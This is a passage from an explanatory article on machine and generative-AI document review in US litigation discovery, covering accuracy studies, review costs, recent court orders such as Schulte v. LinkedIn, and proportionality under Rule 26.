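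The company could instead measure recall directly by sampling the whole collection. Estimating recall within five percentage points may require as many as 385 responsive documents in the sample, which means reading about 19,250 documents if 2 percent of the collection is responsive, or about 1,540 if 25 percent is. Ahmadia and colleagues accept that a wide range for the estimate is sometimes sensible when few documents are responsive, provided the company reports it openly. They reject the idea that a review is complete once recall reaches a fixed figure such as 75 or 80 percent, because a large patent case may justify more searching than a routine employment dispute. They note that lawyers rarely run any such test on an ordinary human review.

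### What the studies found

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known challenge to human document review. It used data from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running evaluation of search systems under the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection held 569,034 emails, of which only 0.3 to 1.5 percent were responsive to each topic. The human assessors missed between 20 and 75 percent of the relevant documents. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) revisits the figures. The technology-assisted reviews ranged from 87 percent recall with roughly 70 percent precision to a little under 70 percent recall with 88 percent precision. The 2011 article concluded that such reviews can give "more accurate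 results than exhaustive manual review, with much lower effort" (quoted in Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Technology-Assisted Review Was Litigation’s First Encounter With AI*).

Tests of generative AI on live cases began in 2024 with *Beyond the Bar*, a study by Omrani and colleagues that Relativity published. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the kind of review manual that lawyers write for human reviewers. GPT-4's recall was 96 percent, compared with about 55 percent for the human reviewers, and its precision was 60 percent.

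In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues, all lawyers at the discovery firm Redgrave, tested Relativity's aiR for Review on a company's finished response to a regulator's subpoena. They excluded about 6 percent of the documents because the tool couldn't process them, then drew a sample of 1,600 emails and attachments. They revised the prompt twice, after two trials on 50 documents each. Two attorneys who had led the original review then each recoded half the sample, with instructions not to defer to the AI or the earlier human coding.

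In the final article, which the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* published in spring 2026, the tool marked 554 documents as responsive and was right about 469 of them, for a precision of 84.7 percent. The attorneys found 559 responsive documents, so recall was 83.9 percent, above the 70 to 75 percent that lawyers commonly accept from TAR. The tool also marked 368 documents, or 23 percent of the sample, as borderline, and 69 of those were responsive. If the company also produced the borderline documents, recall would rise to 96.2 percent and precision would fall to 58.4 percent. If people read them first, the company would get most of the gain in recall and avoid most of the loss in precision, but it would pay for reading almost a quarter of the documents.

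The tool's precision would probably be lower in a typical large collection. About 35 percent of the sample was responsive, compared with 2 percent of the million-document example. The tool wrongly marked 85 of the sample's 1,041 non-responsive documents as responsive, or 8 percent. At the same error rates, it would find about 16,800 of the 20,000 responsive documents in the million-document example but also return about 80,000 non-responsive ones, for a precision of 17 percent. Real collections may be easier, because much of a company's email has nothing to do with the lawsuit. The 2009 reviews had precision of roughly 70 percent or more even though only about 1 percent of the emails were responsive.

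The tool did worse when the answer wasn't in a document's text. One category covered only documents from 2023, but the tool couldn't see the dates stored with each file. It found every correct document, but only 18 percent of the documents it selected were correct. It also couldn't tell whether a box on a form was ticked or connect an attachment to its cover page. The lawyers gave up on using it to categorise a set of industry-specific workpapers. The tool used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Newer models read better, but they still can't use dates that the software doesn't give them.

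Redgrave followed this in June 2026 with a direct comparison. It used 45,004 documents from the public archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt and counted a document as responsive only if it bore on whether the company had obeyed federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. One lawyer reviewed the set with aiR, while 24 reviewers used Relativity's continuous-learning tool. The 24 reviewers worked for the vendor Cimplifi and did not know they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). An outside expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result and marked 73 as responsive.

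Robert Keeling, who co-wrote the study, summarised its results in *Results Are In* on Relativity's website. He reports that generative AI had a recall of 88 percent against the team's 64 percent and an elusion of 1 percent against 3 percent, but a precision of 29 percent against 39 percent. The AI review took 18 hours of attorney time, and the team took 1,123 hours. The recall figures are rough because the sample had only 73 responsive documents, but their confidence intervals (78 to 94 percent for the AI and 52 to 75 percent for the team) do not overlap.

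Cormack and Grossman got the data from Redgrave and disputed the comparison. A document counted as found by the human team only if the learning software put it in the queue and a reviewer then marked it responsive, whereas the AI's documents only had to be selected by the AI. When Cormack and Grossman counted everything the learning software had put in front of the reviewers, its recall was 97 percent. When they instead put the AI's selections through the same human review, the AI's recall fell from 88 to 59.5 percent, slightly below the team's 64. The reviewers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert thought responsive, so no software could have done much better with those reviewers checking its selections.

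This re-analysis is persuasive about accuracy but less so about effort. The learning software reached 97 percent only because the team had reviewed 34,409 documents (76 percent of the collection). Cormack and Grossman concede that producing all of those would probably cost too much. They propose a cheaper alternative, a version of continuous active learning trained on just 2,000 documents coded by the human team, which roughly matched the generative AI. They designed that method themselves, so they are not neutral either. They add that the opioid cases were so widely reported that results on this archive may not apply to less famous disputes.

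The study also showed how a standard check can fail. The team's own test sampled the documents it had set aside and measured recall at 100 percent, according to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, while a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64 percent. When a reviewer wrongly marked a responsive document as non-responsive, the company would have withheld it, and the check could not detect the mistake. A sample of the whole collection, including documents people had read and rejected, would catch such errors, and Ahmadia and colleagues recommend it as the default. Jeremy Pickens, an expert at the legal-services company Elevate, also argued that how a party samples matters more than which technology it chooses (Elevate (2026)).

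### Human coding as the yardstick

All these figures compare a review with some person's opinion about which documents are responsive, and people disagree about that a lot. One way to measure agreement is to take the documents that at least one of two reviewers marked responsive and find the share that both marked. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, that share was 16 to 35 percent between different professional reviewers. One expert who coded the same documents at different times agreed with himself 60 to 81 percent of the time. In the opioid study, the expert and the human team agreed on 32 percent. The expert and the AI agreed on 42 percent when only the AI's firmer answers counted, and on 28 percent when its marginal answers were included.

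Ahmadia and colleagues say that lawyers should not treat human review as a gold standard, yet their own method depends on a qualified lawyer's coding of a sample. To make that coding more reliable, they suggest that the lawyer first code the sample blind, then recheck every document the review classified differently, this time knowing the review's classification. The lawyer may change the original coding but must log any changes.

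After the blind round, Redgrave similarly showed its expert the AI's reasons and quotations for 151 documents that he had marked non-responsive and the AI had marked responsive. He changed ten of them to responsive and six to borderline. Keeling presents this as the AI catching what a careful human had missed. Cameron objects that nobody tested whether the AI's reasons could also have persuaded the expert to change documents he had marked responsive, and that no second expert judged whether the AI was right or merely convincing. People tend to check polished work less carefully, a problem psychologists call automation bias.

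The ten changes barely affect the AI's recall, which rises from 88 percent (64 of 73) to 89 percent (74 of 83), but they raise its precision from 29 to 33 percent. Cameron's objection is a good one, because rechecking only the documents where the AI answered yes and the expert answered no can only help the AI's scores. A fairer review would show an independent expert the disagreements in both directions, without identifying which answers came from the AI.

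Cormack and Grossman take the middle position that human coding is good enough to compare two methods on the same task, but not to establish how many responsive documents exist. That seems right, because responsiveness depends on how a competent lawyer would read the request, so any measurement of it requires a lawyer's judgment. A party that reports "88 percent recall" is therefore reporting how often its machine agreed with its own expert. A requesting party that reads the request differently could get a very different number from the same production.

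### What a document costs to review

Reliable prices are scarce because vendors seldom publish them and courts seldom see the bills. *A Sprint to the Finish*, a guide from the software vendor Everlaw, gives 60 documents an hour as a reasonable pace for a first reading. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that comes to 83 cents for each document a person reads. For technology-assisted review, Ahmadia and colleagues cite a rare court record from the Kansas case *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020). The full process for 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or $2.45 each, which covered much more than reading. The opioid study gives hours for the two newer methods, and the table converts those hours to dollars.

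| Method | Cost per document | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search and human reading | 83 cents per document read | Vendor's pace (Everlaw), assumed $50 an hour |
| TAR | $2.45 per document collected, all costs | Court record from 2020 |
| Continuous active learning | $1.25 per document collected, reviewers' time only | 1,123 hours (Keeling, on a vendor's site), assumed $50 an hour |
| Generative AI review | 16 cents per document collected, plus a software charge | 18 hours (same source), assumed $400 an hour |

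The 16 cents per document would fall in a larger case, because writing and testing a prompt takes about as long for a million documents as for 45,000. For the 1.4 million documents in the full Mallinckrodt archive, the same 18 hours would cost half a cent per document. The software charge is harder to determine. Relativity's subscription includes an allowance of AI use, and the company charges for anything beyond it, but it declined to tell Cormack and Grossman the amounts.

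The underlying model is cheap to run. Providers charge by the token, a unit of about three-quarters of a word. Assuming prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, a document and instructions totaling 4,000 tokens, with a 300-token reply, cost about 1.7 cents to process. A more expensive model may not be a better reviewer. In June 2026 the vendor DecoverAI tested nine models on 100 documents, and the most expensive ranked next to last, according to ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy*. The cheapest, at one sixty-eighth of the price, scored 0.075 below the leader on a 0-to-1 measure combining recall and precision. The sample is too small to rank similar models, but large enough to cast doubt on price as a guide.

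In the million-document example, having the model read the documents would cost about $16,500 at these prices. Checking the 24,000 returned documents for privilege would cost about $20,000 at a contract reviewer's pace and wage, and more if experienced lawyers do it. The company's bill would then depend less on how many documents it searches and more on how many the review returns. A request to search ten more mailboxes would add little cost, but a request worded so loosely that half the mailbox is responsive would still be expensive to answer.

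## What courts require of a party that reviews by machine

The sales manager's former employer saves money on machine review only if a court accepts the result. The Federal Rules require a reasonable search but do not prescribe a method, and a lawyer for the company has to sign a certification that its search was reasonable. Judges have decided the details case by case, mostly in magistrate judges' orders that bind nobody outside the lawsuit. By the mid-2010s they largely agreed that a party may use software to decide which documents its opponent gets, but they still disagree about how much of that process the opponent may inspect.

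### The predictive coding cases

*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) was a sex discrimination suit, like the sales manager's. The defendants, an advertising group and its public relations firm MSL, had about three million documents to search. MSL proposed to train software on examples, a method lawyers then called predictive coding. The plaintiffs did not oppose the method itself, but objected that MSL's plan had no reliable standard for deciding when the software had found enough relevant documents.

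Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in Manhattan, approved the plan. He reasoned that lawyers could not read three million documents at a reasonable cost, that keyword searches missed too much, and that studies such as Grossman and Cormack's suggested software did at least as well as people. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) quotes his assurance to lawyers that they "no longer have to worry about being the 'first' or 'guinea pig'".

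MSL had offered to have its lawyers code a random sample of 2,399 documents, correct the software over seven further rounds, and finally read another 2,399 documents that the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would see every non-privileged document used in training, including those that MSL had marked irrelevant. Peck wrote that this openness made the plan easier to approve. But he refused MSL's request to stop at the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which would cost $200,000 to review at $5 each, holding that nobody could know before the training whether that was a sensible cutoff.

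In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), the parties had already agreed to use TAR and exchange their training documents, so Peck only had to sign the agreement, but he also commented on the state of the law. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is now black letter law", meaning settled, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He wrote that "the decisions are split" on whether that party must show its training examples to the other side when the parties have not agreed to share them. He thought a requesting party had other ways to check the work, such as an estimate of recall at the end, a sample of the rejected documents, or visible gaps in the production. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keywords or human review, because parties would avoid it if disputes over it cost more than the software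 saved.

In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for employment discrimination, wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with her that TAR would be cheaper and better, but refused to order it. He reasoned that the producing party is best placed to choose a method for its own files, and that a court should ask only whether the chosen method is reasonable, even if a better one exists. He added that refusing to use TAR might one day be unreasonable, but that 2016 was too early.

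England reached a similar position in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* (2016), when Master Matthews of the High Court approved predictive coding for about three million documents. Both sides had agreed to it, and reading everything by hand would have cost millions of pounds. Later that year another English judge ordered it over one party's objection. English courts have been more cautious about generative AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* reports that in December 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*, declined either to require or to forbid AI review. The tribunal accepted that the technology could help human reviewers under rigorous checks, but doubted that large language models were adequate for a case of that complexity.

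### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In the reviews that Peck approved, lawyers trained the software by coding documents. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), a large language model worked from written instructions and made the final decisions. The plaintiffs, who paid for LinkedIn's Premium service, say the company monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. They sued in federal court in Northern California in 2022. A proposed settlement failed to win preliminary approval in 2025, and the two sides then turned to LinkedIn's documents.

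The parties already had an ESI protocol, an agreement on how to search for and hand over electronically stored information, which a judge had entered as an order. It required a party to disclose if it planned to use technology-assisted review (TAR) to filter out non-responsive documents. According to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), the parties had negotiated the protocol in 2023, and it did not cover generative AI.

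On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and told them it would use Relativity's aiR for Review, the tool in the Redgrave studies, on the documents the strings returned. The plaintiffs asked for more detail eight days later. LinkedIn replied that it had used no training examples, that the tool was making the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people were checking samples from each category the tool assigned. The strings left 204,444 documents for the tool to review.

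The plaintiffs then asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to bar LinkedIn from running the strings first, to make it run the AI on the complete files of all 19 custodians (the people whose files it was searching), and to make it disclose how well the review was working. She denied all three requests in an order signed June 30 and docketed July 1.

The objection to the search strings has some force, because documents now pass through two filters and each one loses some responsive material. If the strings caught 70 percent of the responsive documents and the AI then found 88 percent of those, as it did in the opioid study, LinkedIn would produce only 62 percent. A test run only on the 204,444 documents would still show 88 percent. But the plaintiffs objected to filtering with search strings before AI review, not to the particular strings LinkedIn used. According to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery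 on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), Beeler noted that they had not argued that any string was too narrow or said that they had raised concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the list.

She also relied on older cases in which courts let parties run keywords before TAR. In one, the *Biomet* hip-implant litigation (2013), the manufacturer used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million before it trained its software. Beeler ordered the two sides to discuss LinkedIn's strings within 21 days and allowed the plaintiffs to raise specific complaints later. ComplexDiscovery had found no further order on the strings by early August.

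Beeler rejected the demand to run the AI on everything because the volume made the burden disproportionate. Two custodians alone had about 800 gigabytes, and the full set would have been several terabytes, with costs for processing, hosting and human review. As in *Hyles*, the requesting party wanted its opponent to make more use of the better technology.

The plaintiffs also wanted elusion estimates, the tool's error rate and the number of people checking its work. Beeler treated this as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the dispute. She quoted a 2024 ruling from the same court, *Taylor v. Google*, under which such inquiries are disfavoured because they rarely bear on the merits or justify their cost. A party that wants one must show a "specific deficiency" in what it received, and "mere speculation" is not enough. The only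 deficiency the plaintiffs had named was that LinkedIn was reviewing just 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that a number alone proved nothing. She also held that LinkedIn had done more than the protocol required. The protocol called only for disclosure of TAR, and she classed aiR as a form of TAR.

Peck (2026), who wrote *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* with a colleague after leaving the bench for private practice, calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness. But the plaintiffs never challenged that use of the tool, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was proper, and her ruling did not depend on the results of LinkedIn's quality-control samples. Toal and colleagues argue that the sampling and validation around the tool made LinkedIn's review defensible, but the plaintiffs learned only that the sampling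 was taking place.

Other judges, including those in the same district, are free to disagree with her. The order is most likely to persuade a court when the protocol is as thin and the complaint as general as they were in her case. Lawyers have still found it reassuring, and ComplexDiscovery counted at least eight analyses by law firms and e-discovery companies within a month. Arnold & Porter welcomes it because, in the firm's view, a language model is just another predictive engine in a process courts already know how to assess.

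### Two more orders from the same court

On July 2, two days after Beeler signed her order, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the same court let a requesting party examine its opponent's review process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is suing Uber over its subscription service, had received about 18,000 documents and an estimate that the production was 25 percent complete. It projected a total of 72,000 and called that "a shockingly low figure". Uber answered that the estimate left out messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the total would be closer to 156,000. Uber was using conventional TAR trained on the decisions of its own reviewers, who were marking about 10 percent of documents responsive.

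According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Hixson refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent because production was due in 11 days. He did not decide whether 75 percent was high enough. But he ordered Uber to hand over 300 randomly chosen, non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the first round of training. The low rate of responsive documents could mean that Uber's search terms were too broad or that its reviewers were too strict, and Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data".

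Uber argued that its training decisions were work product, meaning protected litigation material. Hixson replied that if marking a document non-responsive revealed a lawyer's thinking, so did marking one responsive, and then no party would ever have to produce anything. He followed *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), in which a judge also ordered a sample of 300 documents.

A sample of that size can give a useful estimate of how many responsive documents the reviewers missed. Suppose Uber's reviewers coded 1,000 documents in the first round and marked 100 responsive. If 5 percent of the other 900 were really responsive, the FTC would expect to find about 15 of them in its sample of 300, and the reviewers would have caught only 100 of 145 responsive documents, or 69 percent. If the FTC found none, probably less than 1 percent of the 900 were responsive.

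The two orders are hard to reconcile. In both cases the requesting party began with a suspiciously small number, but Beeler treated it as speculation while Hixson treated it as a reason to collect evidence. Berman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the protocol in *Schulte*, which limited what LinkedIn had to disclose. It also matters that the FTC asked for 300 documents, not a general account of Uber's methods. Uber had benefited from a similar order a year earlier, in litigation over sexual assaults on passengers. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes how the court set up a process that let Uber check samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity against their lawyers' decisions about what was responsive.

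On July 7 a third magistrate judge in the district, Robert Illman, signed a protocol that the parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* had negotiated. It gives the requesting party nearly everything the *Schulte* plaintiffs wanted. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms. A party that uses AI to review documents must identify the model and its version, describe any culling done beforehand and any file types the AI cannot read, and disclose every prompt. If it changes a prompt, it must send the marked-up change within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI rejected, at a 95 percent confidence level with a margin of two points, which takes up to about 2,400 documents or 48 hours of reading. Minerva26 adds that a party that runs search terms before the AI must let its opponent sample what the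 terms excluded.

The protocol's elusion standard is weak. The parties expect elusion to be no higher than 3 percent, but in the million-document example, a review that found nothing would meet that standard. The check is useful only alongside an estimate of recall, or in a collection where culling has already greatly increased the share of relevant documents.

Judge Beeler treated generative AI as technology-assisted review (TAR), while Judge Illman's order has separate rules for it. The two rulings conflict less than Minerva26 suggests, because Illman approved terms the parties had agreed to, and nobody asked him to impose them on an unwilling party.

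### Prompts and confidential documents

No court has yet decided whether a producing party must disclose its review prompts. Berman and colleagues note that lawyers' instructions to human reviewers are work product and generally stay private, and they advise lawyers to label prompts as work product too. A prompt in the sales manager's case might reveal legal strategy by listing the managers the company is worried about and explaining why the complaint matters. It would also contain the company's definition of a responsive message, which the sales manager has a good reason to see.

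The one order to produce prompts concerns an expert witness. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, an environmental group says Shell and others failed to prepare a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for the effects of climate change. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, and her assistant used AI to narrow the defendants' production to a set she could read, and the defendants asked for the prompts. On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to produce them. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) quotes his reason, that "[a]n expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery", and the way she narrowed the documents was part of her methodology.

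The group had argued that prompts were not discoverable at all, and that the parties had in any case agreed not to seek each other's expert "notes, drafts, or communications". Farrish held that an agreement to block otherwise proper discovery "must be quite clear", and this one did not mention prompts. The group also said there were no prompts, only search terms that it had already handed over. Twigger's *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence* recounts Oreskes's testimony that the AI only sifted by keyword and that she read every document it selected. But her assistant had used the word "prompt" in a sworn statement, which Farrish took as evidence that prompts existed. Twigger adds that a language model treats any text it receives as a prompt, so calling the text a search term does not change how the model uses it.

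The order is narrow and may not last. Favro, in *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts*, notes that Farrish did not rule on work product or proportionality. Farrish issued the order as a text entry on the docket, without a written opinion, and the district judge suspended it on June 3 while he considered the group's objection. Its reasoning also fits experts better than document reviewers. An expert testifies, so the other side must be able to test how she reached her opinion, whereas the people or programs that sort a company's email do not appear as witnesses. The order still creates a risk for a party that receives a huge production, because if its expert uses AI to get through the documents, the opponent that sent them may get to see how.

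Other orders address what the receiving party may do with AI. Archie Morgan, a manager, is suing V2X without a lawyer, alleging that the company dismissed him because of his race and national origin and in retaliation for his complaints. A protective order already restricted what each side could do with the other's confidential information. V2X wanted to add limits on AI use and find out which tool Morgan was using. He objected that this would leave him without modern tools while V2X's law firm kept its own.

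In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the US District Court for the District of Colorado held that work product protection covers the way a self-represented litigant uses AI. She also held that typing material into a chatbot does not waive the protection, because the material is very unlikely to reach the opponent. But Morgan had to disclose the name of his tool, because he could not explain how it would reveal his strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Tips for Drafting Protective Orders for AI & Discovery* (2026) notes that she rejected both sides' wording for the new restriction on AI use. Her version, as quoted by Clio, bars anyone from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract limits what the provider can do with it. She told Morgan that in practice this ruled out standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

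The restriction protects real interests, since V2X's confidential material can include other employees' medical and personnel records. It also makes a large production harder for a self-represented plaintiff to handle than for a law firm. The firm can buy AI review under a contract that meets the conditions, but a self-represented plaintiff who receives 20,000 messages marked confidential has to find a provider that offers such a contract or spend ten weeks reading. A company could try to keep its opponent from using an inexpensive AI tool by marking most of its production confidential. A plaintiff like Morgan would then have to challenge the markings, probably document by document.

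### What a requesting party can show

Under *Schulte*, a court leaves the review method to the producing party until somebody shows that the method has failed. This is sensible because, as Toal and colleagues explain, the producing party knows its own systems best. Without the requirement to show failure, any opponent could force an inquiry into any review by saying that it felt uneasy.

The producing party searches on behalf of its adversary, who sees only what the search found. Suppose the sales manager receives 900 messages. If the company had 1,000 responsive messages, its review was very good, but if it had 1,350, the review missed a third. She can't tell which is true from the 900 messages alone. ComplexDiscovery makes the same point about elusion, which nobody can measure without data that the producing party holds.

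A dismissed employee can sometimes find a gap in her employer's production. If it contains nothing from the week of her dismissal, she can argue to a judge that managers must have written something. ComplexDiscovery suggests comparing the production with other sources and looking for missing people and broken email threads. Two companies that emailed each other for years can make this comparison well, because each has copies of many of the same messages. An individual with a few dozen emails has much less to compare.

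Such checks also work only when the missing documents cluster. A review that lost a third of the messages at random would leave no gap she could point to. She would also have no way to notice if the review lost every message in which her supervisors called her "the Ohio problem", because she has never heard the nickname. The rule in *Schulte* is therefore much better at catching an incomplete production, such as one missing a custodian or a month, than a review that failed to recognize relevant documents.

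### How a party could game the review

A producing party might also make its review miss documents on purpose. Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano catalogued how this could happen in TAR in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022). They considered deliberate abuse and honest mistakes together, since both can enter at the same steps, and examined the training examples, the cutoff and the validation sample.

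A lawyer can skew a machine review most through its training examples, because the software copies the decisions it learns from. If a lawyer wrongly marks a few dozen sarcastic remarks about a sales manager as non-responsive, the software will rank similar remarks low throughout the collection, whereas a biased human reviewer affects only the documents he reads. Choosing examples that leave out a whole type of document, such as chat messages, can have a similar effect even if every example is marked correctly.

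A cutoff determines how much the producing party may miss. With a recall target of 75 percent, as in Uber's case, a company with 20,000 responsive documents can leave out 5,000. Recall counts every responsive document equally, so a production might include 15,000 routine performance reports, miss the five emails that would decide the case, and still meet the target. The missing documents are the ones the software ranked lowest because they least resembled the examples, and people who are hiding something tend to write unusual messages.

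The validation sample is supposed to catch all this, but the producing party usually draws and codes it. If the lawyer who trained the software too narrowly also codes the sample, the same narrow reading will make the review look accurate. A party can also draw several samples and report only the best. In the million-document example, one sample of 300 rejected documents had a 29 percent chance of showing no misses, so a party that drew three would have about a 64 percent chance of being able to report none.

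Nobody knows how often lawyers do any of this. Those who do can lose their licences, and software usually records who coded each document. Guha and colleagues' catalogue is evidence of what an outsider could not detect, and the honest mistakes it also lists are probably much more common.

Generative AI removes some of these openings and adds others. It has no training examples to skew, so Hixson's remedy in the Uber case would not work for LinkedIn's tool as it stands. The nearest equivalent would be a random sample of the documents the AI rejected. The definition of responsiveness is now in a prompt of perhaps a few pages, whereas older software spread it over thousands of coding decisions. A lawyer can narrow the definition by adding a phrase such as "only if the message directly discusses the decision to dismiss". An opponent who could read the prompt would spot that phrase in minutes,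 which was never possible with a trained model. Berman and colleagues report that Relativity's tool gives a reason for each decision and an argument against it, so it would be possible to sample the rejected documents with the strongest counterarguments. Whether an opponent can see any of this depends on the protocol or the judge.

### Opacity and the right to take part

The legal scholar Seth Endo argued in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice* (2018) that due process includes a norm of participation, meaning that people should be able to take part in proceedings that decide their rights. He argued that opaque software such as predictive coding can erode that norm, so even an accurate and honest review may be unfair to the other side.

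The sales manager's lawyer can read a list of search terms, point out that nobody in Ohio used the word "termination", and suggest "let go", but she cannot do that with a trained model. In *Schulte*, the judge told the parties to discuss the 25 search strings, which the plaintiffs had seen, while LinkedIn kept the instructions for the AI that made the final decisions.

The usual reply is that human review was never open either. Lawyers did not send their review manuals to the other side, and they rarely measured how much their reviewers missed. In the opioid study the reviewers rejected about a third of the documents that the expert thought responsive, and in an ordinary lawsuit nobody would have found out. This is a good argument against special rules for machines, and it was part of Peck's reasoning in *Rio Tinto*, but it is a weaker defence of secrecy. A lawyer who wants 24 human reviewers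 to skip awkward emails has to tell 24 people, any of whom might object or talk, whereas one person can write a prompt that tells a machine to skip them. If neither method has been open, it may make more sense to sample the results of both than to exempt both.

Producing parties also argue that discovery on discovery creates more disputes, and the Shell case supports them. The expert disclosed her use of AI in May 2025, and the defendants questioned her about it that September. According to Twigger, the two sides then negotiated for four hours in April 2026 on the judge's orders, and a hearing, a ruling, an objection and a stay followed. After a year they still disagreed about the prompts, which the expert had used only to narrow down what she read. A demand for metrics is also easy to write and can be expensive to answer, so a requesting party could use it to impose costs, as with an overbroad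 document request.

Agreeing on the checks in advance avoids most of that. The parties in *Cerebras* did so, and Minerva26 advises requesting parties to negotiate for disclosure at the outset, because they will not get it later by motion. The terms have to be definite. In *ESI and Deposition Protocol for Andersen v Stability AI* (2025), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, choosing between rival drafts in a copyright case, quoted an earlier ruling that "an ESI protocol has to be specific or it doesn't mean anything".

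But parties bargain based on what they expect a court to order if they can't agree. If the court would follow *Schulte*, a company has little reason to tell an individual plaintiff more than the name of its review tool. A company that expects the court to order a sample of 300 documents might offer something similar to avoid the motion. The default rule therefore matters most to litigants who have nothing to offer in exchange.

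A random sample is a good candidate for that default because a judge does not have to guess at motives or understand the software. It costs little compared with a year of motions, and it does not reveal the prompt. Companies can fairly object that sampling exposes documents their opponents have no right to see. A protective order can restrict the sample to the opponent's lawyers, or a neutral expert can read it and report only the number of mistakes.

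The sample size has to suit the set of documents being sampled. A sample of 300 could reveal a lot to the FTC about training decisions in which one document in ten was responsive, but it would reveal little about the 976,000 rejected documents in the million-document example. It would contain about one missed document if the review had found 80 percent of the responsive documents, and about three if the review had found only half. Chance could easily produce either number in both cases. With a sample of 2,000, the figures would be about eight and twenty, which a judge could tell apart.

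## Proportionality when searching becomes cheap

The most direct remedy for a search that may have missed something is a wider search. The sales manager's lawyer can ask the company to add two more executives' mailboxes, or another two years of messages. The company's main defence is proportionality, which depends partly on cost, so that defence weakens as searching gets cheaper.

### The test

Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules lets a party obtain unprivileged information that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". Engstrom and Gelbach reproduce the six factors a judge must consider. The table applies them to the sales manager's request.

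| Factor | In the sales manager's case |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues at stake | Protecting people who complain of discrimination matters beyond the money |
| Amount in controversy | About $200,000 |
| The parties' relative access to the information | The company holds nearly all of it |
| The parties' resources | The company can afford far more than she can |
| Importance of the discovery in resolving the issues | Her supervisor's messages bear on motive, but sales records from other regions hardly do |
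| Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit | Ten weeks of reading against the chance of finding a decisive email |

The rule gives the factors no weights, and some critics complain that this leaves too much to the judge. Only the last factor depends directly on the cost of searching, but it is the easiest one to argue about with figures.

The proportionality test dates from 1983. Until 2015 it was listed among the reasons for a judge to limit discovery. The 2015 amendment made it part of the definition of what a party may request, so lawyers have to consider it before a judge gets involved. The rulemakers acted after the 2010 Duke conference, where many participants complained that costs were disproportionate and that judges seldom applied the limit. They added the factor on the parties' relative access to information and deleted a phrase about discovery "reasonably calculated"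 to lead to admissible evidence, which many lawyers had mistaken for the definition of scope. Engstrom and Gelbach point out that the operative text otherwise changed little.

The committee's note to the amendment supports both sides. It says that the party with more information will often carry more of the burden, "and properly so", but that a party's wealth does not justify unlimited requests. It also encourages courts to consider computer-based searching to reduce the burden. A company may generally choose its own review method, but it will struggle to object to the cost of human review if reliable software would do the job for a tenth of the price. In *Chevron v. Donziger* (2013), a federal judge in Manhattan rejected a claim of burden and observed that predictive coding allowed review at a "fraction of the cost".

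### Refusing, limiting and shifting the cost

Even without an objection, a judge must also limit discovery that is duplicative, that the requester could get more cheaply elsewhere, or that the requester has already had ample opportunity to obtain. A producing party that leaves out sources as not reasonably accessible has to prove the burden or cost. The judge can still order a search if the requester shows good cause, and can attach conditions, including payment.

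The leading case on who pays for discovery is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003). Zubulake sued the bank for sex discrimination and retaliation, and wanted emails that survived only on backup tapes. Judge Shira Scheindlin had UBS restore a sample of five tapes, which contained about 600 relevant emails. She then ordered Zubulake to pay a quarter of the estimated $166,000 cost of restoring and searching the rest. UBS had to pay the remainder, plus an estimated $108,000 for its lawyers to review the results. Scheindlin would consider shifting costs only for data that was hard to access, and her factors included how closely the request was tailored and how the cost compared with the amount at stake.

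Since 2015, Rule 26(c) has expressly allowed courts to shift discovery costs, although the committee wrote in its note that this should not become common practice. If software makes old archives easy to search, fewer sources will count as inaccessible, so under Scheindlin's approach fewer requesters will have to pay.

### How a cheaper search can produce a bigger bill

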